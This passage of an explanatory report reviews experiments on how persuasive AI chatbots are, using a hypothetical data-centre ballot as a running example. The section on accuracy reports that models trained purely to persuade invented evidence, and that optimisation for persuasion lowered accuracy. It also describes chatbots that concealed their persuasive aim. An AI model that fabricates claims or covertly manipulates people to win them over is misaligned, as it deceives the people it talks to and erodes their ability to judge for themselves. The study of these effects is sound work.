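The choice of issues probably helped the chatbots persuade people. For one part of the study, the researchers selected ten questions on which public support was moderate, so that opinion could move either way. For the rest, they removed topics too specific to Britain to make sense elsewhere. Both choices are sensible in a study of persuasion in general, but they make it unlikely that many participants were arguing about something planned near their homes.

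### Chatbots against skilled humans

In most earlier comparisons, chatbots and human persuaders were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The combined result was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither had a clear advantage.

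But results varied widely around that average, and most of the comparisons don't resemble a conversation with a current chatbot. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when Hölbling and colleagues finished their search in May 2025. When they accounted for the model, format and subject together, AI did better in interactive conversations than in single messages. They warn against relying on that result, because 12 data points are very few for an analysis with so many factors.

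*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used newer models, live conversation and much stronger human opponents. The same lead researcher, Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with colleagues between October 2025 and May 2026. Three measured attitudes and the fourth measured charitable donations.

The attitude experiments covered ten policy positions and used the same before-and-after ratings as the earlier British study. The software randomly connected each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader online at the same time, or a control conversation with ChatGPT. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

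The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All were instructed to argue by supplying plenty of information, the most effective approach in the earlier British study.

The researchers recruited four groups of people to compete against the chatbots. The first was a representative sample of 132 British workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had no preparation, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus.

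The second group came from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed over four elimination rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The 87 who took part earned £24 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were. The bonus averaged about £8, and would have been £15 for someone exactly as persuasive as the AI.

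The third group was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted to argue the ten issues on which they expected to be most persuasive, and they had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. They competed for the same prizes and bonuses as the tournament winners.

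The last group, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
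| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In each row, the human effect and AI's lead add up to about 12.9 points, which is AI's own effect across the three attitude experiments. For the first two experiments alone, without the canvassers, the researchers estimated an effect of 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for the same information-heavy approach in the earlier British study. Better models may explain the increase, but the conversations were also longer and the issues were different.

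An average could obscure a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, four below the AI average. A cruder calculation that doesn't correct for luck put three of 318 estimates significantly above the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results if everyone were as persuasive as the AI.

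AI also had a significant lead on all ten issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. The lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position. That may partly be because people who already agree have little room to agree more.

Of the people who opposed the position before talking to the AI, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. At the AI's rate, a campaign against a moratorium would have won over more than enough voters to overturn the overall majority against data centres in November 2026, if every opponent had talked to the chatbot just before voting and responded as the British participants did.

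The rate would probably be lower in a real town. The 48% includes anyone who would have changed their answer after an unrelated chat. AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points over the human persuaders is the safer number, because both groups answered the same questions twice. Many of the people who switched sides had also probably been only mildly opposed, so a modest shift was enough.

### Why coaching the debaters did not close the gap

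After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for training. The researchers built a tool that let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations and see how far each one had changed the other person's opinion. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued the same issues again for the same rewards.

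The debaters did learn from it, writing messages 19% longer and making 54% more factual claims, up from about three per conversation to between four and five. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may have been luck. Measured within the first two experiments, AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

Coaching could change what the debaters wrote, but they still wrote far more slowly than the AI. After training, they took 110 seconds on average to write a reply of 59 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The AI's conversations also had more turns, about 6.5 compared with 4.7, so it wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, while a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

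To test this explanation, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged 55 words. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Conversations with the slower AI had as many turns as those with the fast one, so the number of turns doesn't explain the fast version's advantage.

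The experiment's rules held the humans back somewhat. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A residents' group that opposes a data centre could prepare its best answers in advance and paste them in, or use a chatbot itself. The experiment shows that people who write every message by hand will struggle to match AI in a text conversation, but not that an organised opposition would.

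The comparison with debaters is also of limited use to a developer, who would not hire 56 champion debaters to talk to the residents of an Ohio town. The realistic alternatives to AI are canvassers, leaflets and advertisements. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, and it does not have to be paid £140 an hour.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone. About two-thirds of the participants in the three attitude experiments (2,782 people) rated the same policy positions again. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

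| | Right after the conversation | In September 2026 | Margin of error in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, about 14% of AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the researchers registered their plan in advance only for the main experiments. But people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans returned at similar rates, so the comparison between them is probably fair.

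The 1.9 points that lasted look like a real change of mind. Participants in survey experiments may say what they think the researchers want to hear, but someone who did that in a chat about housing in October would be unlikely to remember to do it again the following September. A wish to please the researchers could still explain some of the 11 points that faded.

Two earlier studies measured durability after one month and found much more of the effect intact. In the United States, Vargiu and Nai report, about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference remained. In Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% remained. (News Central TV gives about half for Britain, but the paper's own figures are lower.)

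The simplest explanation for the difference is the extra nine months. The 14% that remained after ten months suggests that most of the fading happens early and that a small remainder lasts much longer. If the effect faded at a constant rate and 40% survived the first month, only 16% would be left after the second and almost nothing by the tenth. The two British results are fairly close when measured in points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, and 36% of that, a little over 3 points, remained after one month, compared with 1.9 points after ten.

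Other differences between the studies may matter too. The one-month result covers only GPT-4o, which used a range of tactics from storytelling to moral appeals. The AI persuaders in 2026 were newer and relied on large numbers of facts, many of which people may forget. The issues were different, and ten months of news gave participants more chances to hear the other side. No study has yet measured the same people at both one month and ten, so researchers can't separate these causes from the passage of time.

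How much the fading matters depends on when people decide. A conversation in the last days before a ballot could keep most of its effect until polling day. A conversation held when a council adopts a year-long moratorium would have lost most of its effect by the time the council considers an extension. A developer could try talking to residents repeatedly, but the researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

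The new figures can be applied to the invented town of 10,000 voters, where 300 supporters of the moratorium agreed to talk to the developer's chatbot. If 48% of them change sides, the developer wins over 144 people. If the conversations take place just before the vote and half of the 144 turn out, 72 votes switch to the developer's side and the moratorium's margin shrinks from 1,000 to 856. If the conversations take place ten months earlier and only 14% of the converts stay converted, about 20 remain, and the developer gains 10 votes if half of them turn out. The second result is only a rough guide, because the share of converts who stay converted may differ from the share of the point shift that lasts. But it is close to the seven or eight votes that a much less persuasive chatbot would win if half of its converts stayed converted.

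### From paid volunteers to an angry town

The participants in these experiments had signed up to take part in research for money. In the 2026 study they earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. Many residents of a town fighting a data centre would refuse to start the conversation, and they might also be the hardest to persuade. Waldron reports Rand's own warning that chatbots can persuade only the people who engage with them.

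Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) quotes two outside researchers who reviewed the British study and the study of voters. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo thought both were robust, but pointed out that volunteers who know they are in an experiment may not behave like voters in a campaign. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome suspected that the experiments understate AI's influence, because participants had one brief exchange, whereas in daily life people constantly meet AI inside search engines and messaging apps they already trust.

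Quattrociocchi's argument is plausible for an assistant someone uses every day, but weaker for a chatbot that a distrusted developer sends to residents. Researchers with no stake in the answer ran the chatbots in the experiments. Knowing that the persuader is a machine seems to matter less. Participants in the December 2025 studies knew this, those in the 2026 study had not been told, and the effects were large in both British experiments.

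The persuaders in the 2026 study were also strangers to the people they talked to. In a local dispute, the case against a data centre often comes from a neighbour, a colleague or a member of the same church. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience knows and trusts, and cites research showing that text messages from friends can be unusually effective. AI's results against debaters with eight hours of preparation are therefore a poor guide to how it would compare with a neighbour who has read the whole planning application.

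Each participant also heard only one side, and answered the questions right after the conversation, before anyone could reply to what the AI had told them. Residents of a town with a moratorium on the ballot, by contrast, hear from both sides for months.

The comparison between AI and skilled humans has so far used only written conversations, but much of local politics is spoken, at public hearings, on doorsteps and outside the school gate. Humans may be more persuasive in person than in a chat window, although earlier research gives only limited support for this. One set of experiments found that political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text.

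The hardest question is how much the effect depends on the subject. The debaters in the 2026 study chose issues on which they expected to change minds, so the AI was also arguing about issues where persuasion was likely to be easier. These were national policies, and participants had nothing to lose by giving way. A resident who gives way on a data centre may have to live with the noise, and will remember that after the conversation. The presidential experiment also shows that a chatbot can do little to persuade people who have already made up their minds.

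However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites earlier experiments in which new information moved people by similar amounts whatever they believed at the start. Opinion about data centres is also recent, and the Annenberg surveys show that it can change quickly. Many people may know little about how a data centre uses water or what it would pay in tax, and a chatbot could tell them a lot in a 14-minute conversation.

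In a town like Sunbury, a single conversation might therefore move residents with no firm view by ten points or more, at least for a few weeks. It might move those strongly opposed to data centres by two or three points, which would still leave them voting for the limit.

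## What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Chatbots seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information. How developers train and instruct a model affects its persuasiveness more than its size does, and much more than information about the listener does. Most of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which varied these factors separately across hundreds of British political issues.

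| What changes | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be zero) | 7.3 |
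| Instruction to supply information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 |

The gains can't simply be added together, because the researchers measured them on different models and in different experiments.

### Size and post-training

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power its developer used in initial training. The largest model used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. On average, each tenfold increase added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect, with an error range of 1.1 to 2.1.

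The clearest evidence on size comes from open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers gave these models identical post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and found that persuasion rose 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in size. Commercial developers each use their own undisclosed post-training, and size made no reliable difference among their models. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although the other two are probably much larger.

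The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version, though the two are about the same size. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training. They estimate that a developer would need about a hundred times more computing power to get a similar gain from size alone.

OpenAI presumably did not design that update to win political arguments. The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training intended to make models more persuasive. The first trained models to imitate thousands of conversations that had gone well in an earlier experiment, but it made little or no difference.

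The second method used a reward model, a separate AI system that scores a chatbot's replies. The researchers trained it on past conversations and how far each one had shifted the participant's opinion. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafts several replies as it normally would, and the listener sees only the one that the reward model predicts will shift their opinion most.

A reward model chooses between a chatbot's draft replies, so it helps only if the drafts differ. Commercial models may write more uniform drafts, which may be why the reward model added only 0.6 points to their persuasiveness, compared with 2.3 points for open models. With a reward model, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A data-centre developer or a residents' group would therefore not need the largest models, and the safeguards in AI companies'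 own products would not stop them.

### Instructions

A campaign can change a chatbot's instructions without training the model. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain request.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which persuasion researchers have recommended for human campaigners, both did worse than the plain request. Moral reframing means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's views at length before making a case. The researchers caution that these methods may suit people better than AI, since listeners may not believe that a chatbot cares about them. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, human persuaders who said they had relied on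 stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

### Personalisation

Personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments, despite a common worry that AI will exploit personal data to find each voter's weak spot. It added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. Other tests also used details such as age, education and party to train the chatbot or choose its replies.

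Other studies have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuading someone by 81%. If the odds started even, the chance of success would rise from 50% to about 64%. However, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, so part of the increase may come from GPT-4 itself rather than from personalisation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's personality or ideology beat generic ones, though some of those results are based only on how persuasive people thought a message was.

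Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested AI-written appeals for donations in two studies. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

The British study's small estimate is the most reliable one for political conversations because its sample was large. The effect may be small because people reveal what they care about as they talk. A resident who asks about noise will get an answer about noise, whether or not the chatbot has data on them. A developer would probably gain little from buying data on a town's voters.

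### Conversation or a single message

GPT-4o's written messages had about two-thirds of the effect of its conversations, and the British researchers found much the same for GPT-4.5.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found a smaller gap between a conversation and a single message. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message. Measured against a control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (margin of error 58% to 101%).

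That message responded to reasons the person had just typed in, which a leaflet can't do. A developer could come closer with a web page that asks residents for their main objection and answers it once.

### Claim density

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. "The site will use 200,000 gallons of water a day" counts as a claim, while "this town deserves better" does not.

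*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that the instructions that led chatbots to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When told to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models. The study used GPT-4o to extract more than 466,000 claims from its conversations, and checked a sample of GPT-4o's counts against those of professional fact-checkers.

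The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so they can be confident that the instructions changed both the number of claims and the persuasive effect. That doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since an instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the quality of its reasoning.

Costello and colleagues tested this more directly by telling a chatbot to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. In their first experiment, it reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard chatbot. A third chatbot, told to inform people and not to persuade them, did as well as the standard one.

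Presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, and neither did warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered political issues, reports that disclosing the intent to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive. People who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but those with low trust still moved more than 10 points.

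Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so evidence may matter more there than in politics. In a data-centre dispute, a chatbot could bring facts to an argument about water or electricity bills, but it would have less to offer someone who simply doesn't want a large technology company in town.

Newer models may supply more facts than older ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reused the persuasion instructions and 60 of the issues from the earlier British study. Its chatbot made about two claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. The paper suggests the newer model is the most likely reason, but it didn't test the two models side by side.

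### What happened when researchers slowed the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether the AI beat debaters through volume. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than at full speed, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Participants' ratings suggest that the limits mainly made the AI less informative. The limits reduced ratings for strength of argument and for how much participants had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only six or seven. Participants also found the slower AI more human.

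Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect, and predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. At the same number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between the full-speed AI and the humans, including the debaters.

The test shows that AI needs its normal speed and length to beat skilled humans in text, but not which of the two matters, because the researchers limited both at once. Testing a slow AI with long messages, or a fast one with short messages, would have helped to separate them. The slower AI also paused for about 92 seconds before each reply, which is long enough for a reader to think of an objection. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to argue back. Opinions formed with less thought tend not to last, so they would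 then have expected AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', but it didn't.

Claim density can't be the whole explanation either. The slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made between four and five, yet they were equally persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have had more effect. When the researchers included the slower AI in their comparison, they estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the margin of error just includes zero.

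Extra claims probably also bring diminishing returns. When the AI made 25 fewer claims, its effect fell by 4.2 points, less than the 7.5 points expected at 0.3 points per claim.

The researchers offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually.

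These explanations would lead to different campaigns. If matching arguments to the listener matters most, a canvasser who asks what a resident is worried about could do well with two or three good facts. If the number of arguments matters most, a list of weak ones might work just as well, at least until someone checks it.

Costello and colleagues provide a little evidence against the idea that making more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive. They told one version of their chatbot to be brief, which halved the length of its messages and cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, and this version was no less persuasive. But their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, and at 0.3 points per claim, eight fewer claims would reduce the effect by only about 2.5 points.

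### The cost in accuracy

About 81% of the chatbots' claims in the British experiments were accurate, according to ratings by a search-enabled version of GPT-4o that closely matched those of human fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
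|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be zero) | +4.9 |

Telling a chatbot to supply information also made it less accurate. The later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. In the conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

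False claims might be more persuasive because they can be more dramatic than the truth, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told one open model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across their experiments, among chatbots that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive.

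Training a model purely to persuade can have a much larger effect on its honesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models prosecute cases from historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the models moved a juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the models invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after it. Some of the inventions were errors that the models failed to recognise as false, even when asked outside the role of prosecutor.

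The experiment shows that a developer who rewards a model only for persuading can end up with one that makes things up, even without asking for that. The juror was another AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people would believe the same inventions. Honest arguments also swayed the juror, and Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by guiding the models towards acceptable tactics and penalising the others. Developers can therefore make a model persuasive without losing much accuracy if they are willing to train for both.

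Listeners alone are unlikely to keep chatbots honest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants rated how much they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between that rating and the actual share of false claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, but participants would have struggled to tell which kind they were talking to.

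In a town with an organised campaign against a data centre, though, somebody would probably check the chatbot's claims about water use or tax revenue. If the numbers were wrong, residents who already distrusted the developer would have another reason to distrust it.

### Do more capable models persuade better?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive. This seems to conflict with the British finding that model size matters less than post-training.

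The researchers tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all newer than those in the British experiments, on 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about two American issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their results can't be compared directly with shifts on a 100-point scale.

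In their first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots again did better than an advertisement, though the researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it to match their participants. In that study, which used an older Claude model, AI and human persuasion were about equally effective.

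A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models, with both a plain instruction to persuade and the information instruction from the British study.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The numbers are percentage points, and the margins of error for the combined results overlap. But the ranking was fairly stable, with a Claude model first overall and Grok 4 last in both experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was also consistently the most persuasive model in the contest with human experts.

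The two studies don't really conflict on model size. A model's general ability depends on its post-training as well as on the computing power used in its initial training. Chen and colleagues compared finished products, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. A newer model could be more persuasive because of its post-training, which would be consistent with the British experiments.

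The evidence that general ability makes chatbots persuasive is also weaker than the evidence that these chatbots persuade people more than advertisements do. Chen and colleagues didn't test how persuasiveness varies with any measure of ability, and their comparison with older models relies on a separate study. Grok 4 doesn't fit their conclusion well. They report that it scored about twice as high on a difficult academic test as OpenAI's o3, which was released three months earlier, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in November. The differences between companies suggest that training choices matter a lot.

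The two studies conflict on whether telling a chatbot to supply information makes it more persuasive. It clearly did in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall benefit, because it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. They also had an AI model rate how heavily each conversation relied on named sources, evidence and numbers, and found no link between that rating and how far people changed their minds.

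Differences in design may explain part of this. The British researchers counted every checkable claim, including those without a source or a number. They also covered hundreds of issues, while the American study covered only two. Many Americans had probably already heard the main facts about the minimum wage. The models also differed, and a newer model may offer plenty of facts without being asked, so the instruction mostly adds citations.

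In the American study, people changed their minds most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to do something, such as call their state representative, and least where it spent its time rebutting them. Chen and colleagues warn against treating these patterns as causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind, and to rebut someone who is not.

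The disagreement also affects how to interpret the three attitude experiments with human experts, where every AI persuader used the information instruction. If that instruction makes GPT models less persuasive, those experiments may have understated how persuasive they can be. A campaign that wanted the most persuasive chatbot for a data-centre vote would have to test several models and instructions on people like the voters it wanted to persuade.

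## Do changed opinions turn into political action?

A few minutes with a chatbot can lead people to sign a real petition or donate real money. But most people who act already agreed with the cause, and the arguments that change the most minds don't produce the most action. In a town where most residents oppose a data centre, a chatbot that gets people to act should therefore usually help the opponents more than the developer. The main exception is a low-turnout vote in which only the developer mobilises its supporters.

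### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* covers two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026 by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues. Each participant got one of eight petitions from real campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to sign, and was instructed not to reveal that aim. The control group instead chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

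To sign, participants had to open a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The persuasive conversations with the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The second experiment used newer models, two new petitions and strategies designed to produce action. Those strategies explain only part of the increase, because chatbots told only to give facts about the issue also had a larger effect than in the first experiment, about 16 points compared with 12.

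The effects on donations were smaller but clear. In the first experiment, participants could donate some of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave 8p more on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they raised with the petition's organisers rather than switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, participants who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisers.

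The chatbot only slightly increased the effort people made for the cause. Participants could click a button up to 100 times, and each click earned the organisation 3p. Those in the persuasive conversations made only 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about 7p. When the researchers left out the petition on child poverty, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Repeatedly clicking a button is not much like political action, but it was the only task in these experiments that tested whether people would keep doing something tedious.

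### Why the best arguments did not bring the most signatures

The researchers also compared 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, each combining one of five AI models with one of three types of instruction. They measured how much each version raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. If people signed because their minds had changed, the versions that raised support most should also have raised signing most. But the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which was also too weak to distinguish from zero.

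The comparison covered only fifteen versions and eight strategies, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. Because the result compares chatbots rather than individuals, it doesn't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. But it does mean that a ranking of models by how well they change opinions, such as the one by Chen, Kalla and Le, may not show which model would collect the most signatures.

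Giving facts made chatbots better at changing opinions but no better at getting signatures. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost equal. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

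| What the chatbot did | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Led the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Appealed to emotion, to the person's self-image or to future regret, or showed what one person's action achieves (four separate strategies) | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
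| Gave facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The most likely explanation is that opinions and signatures changed among different people. Attitudes shifted mostly among participants who were not already firm supporters of the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who were. A list of facts can teach a lot to someone unsure whether facial recognition is a problem, but less to someone who already opposes it. Firm supporters may not have signed because nobody had asked them, they meant to do it later, or they doubted that one signature would matter. A plan or a direct request addresses those obstacles better than another statistic.

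Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. In the first experiment, the chatbot versions that participants said taught them the most also tended to change attitudes the most, with a correlation of 0.87. Reported learning had no detectable relationship with signing. The comparison between supporters and everyone else was exploratory and needs repeating, but a check suggested that the pattern did not arise only because firm supporters were already near the top of the scale.

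### Raising money against professional canvassers

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* did not compare chatbots with human persuaders, but the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did. It measured donations instead of signatures. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a neutral chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

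Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI's lead was 14.7p, with a margin of error from 11.3p to 18.1p. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, which is different from giving general facts about child poverty.

The AI's lead over the canvassers looks smaller when measured by how many people donated. The share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. Each voter has only one vote, so the 6-point difference is a better guide than the amount donated to what AI might add at the polls. As in the attitude experiments, the canvassers had to type their appeals.

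In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. They no longer detected an effect from either the AI or the canvassers, which suggests that a conversation can produce a donation without making someone a regular donor.

That may not matter for a petition, because a signature still counts after the signer has lost interest. A campaign that needs votes would probably have to contact people again shortly before polling day.

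### From a petition to a vote

The petition experiments made it about as easy as possible to act. The request came during the conversation, the web page was one click away, and participants were already being paid for their time. Voting takes more effort, because a voter has to be registered, remember the date and perhaps travel to a polling station. Even the signatures needed to put a measure on an American ballot generally have to be handwritten by registered voters, so a chatbot alone could not collect them as these experiments did.

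The evidence suggests much smaller effects on voting. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the candidate experiments that Rand helped to lead, also reports how likely participants said they were to vote. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for a person's own candidate raised that likelihood by about two points more than one that argued for the rival. Among supporters who had been less than certain to vote, the difference was four to five points. In Canada there was no reliable overall effect, and in Poland only one candidate's supporters became more likely to vote.

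These are stated intentions, and more than half of the Americans had already said they were 100% certain to vote. The results still show the same division as the petition experiments, with opinions changing mainly among opponents and willingness to vote rising mainly among supporters. Americans who heard the case for the other candidate remained just as likely to say they would vote, so a developer should not expect its arguments to stop opponents from voting.

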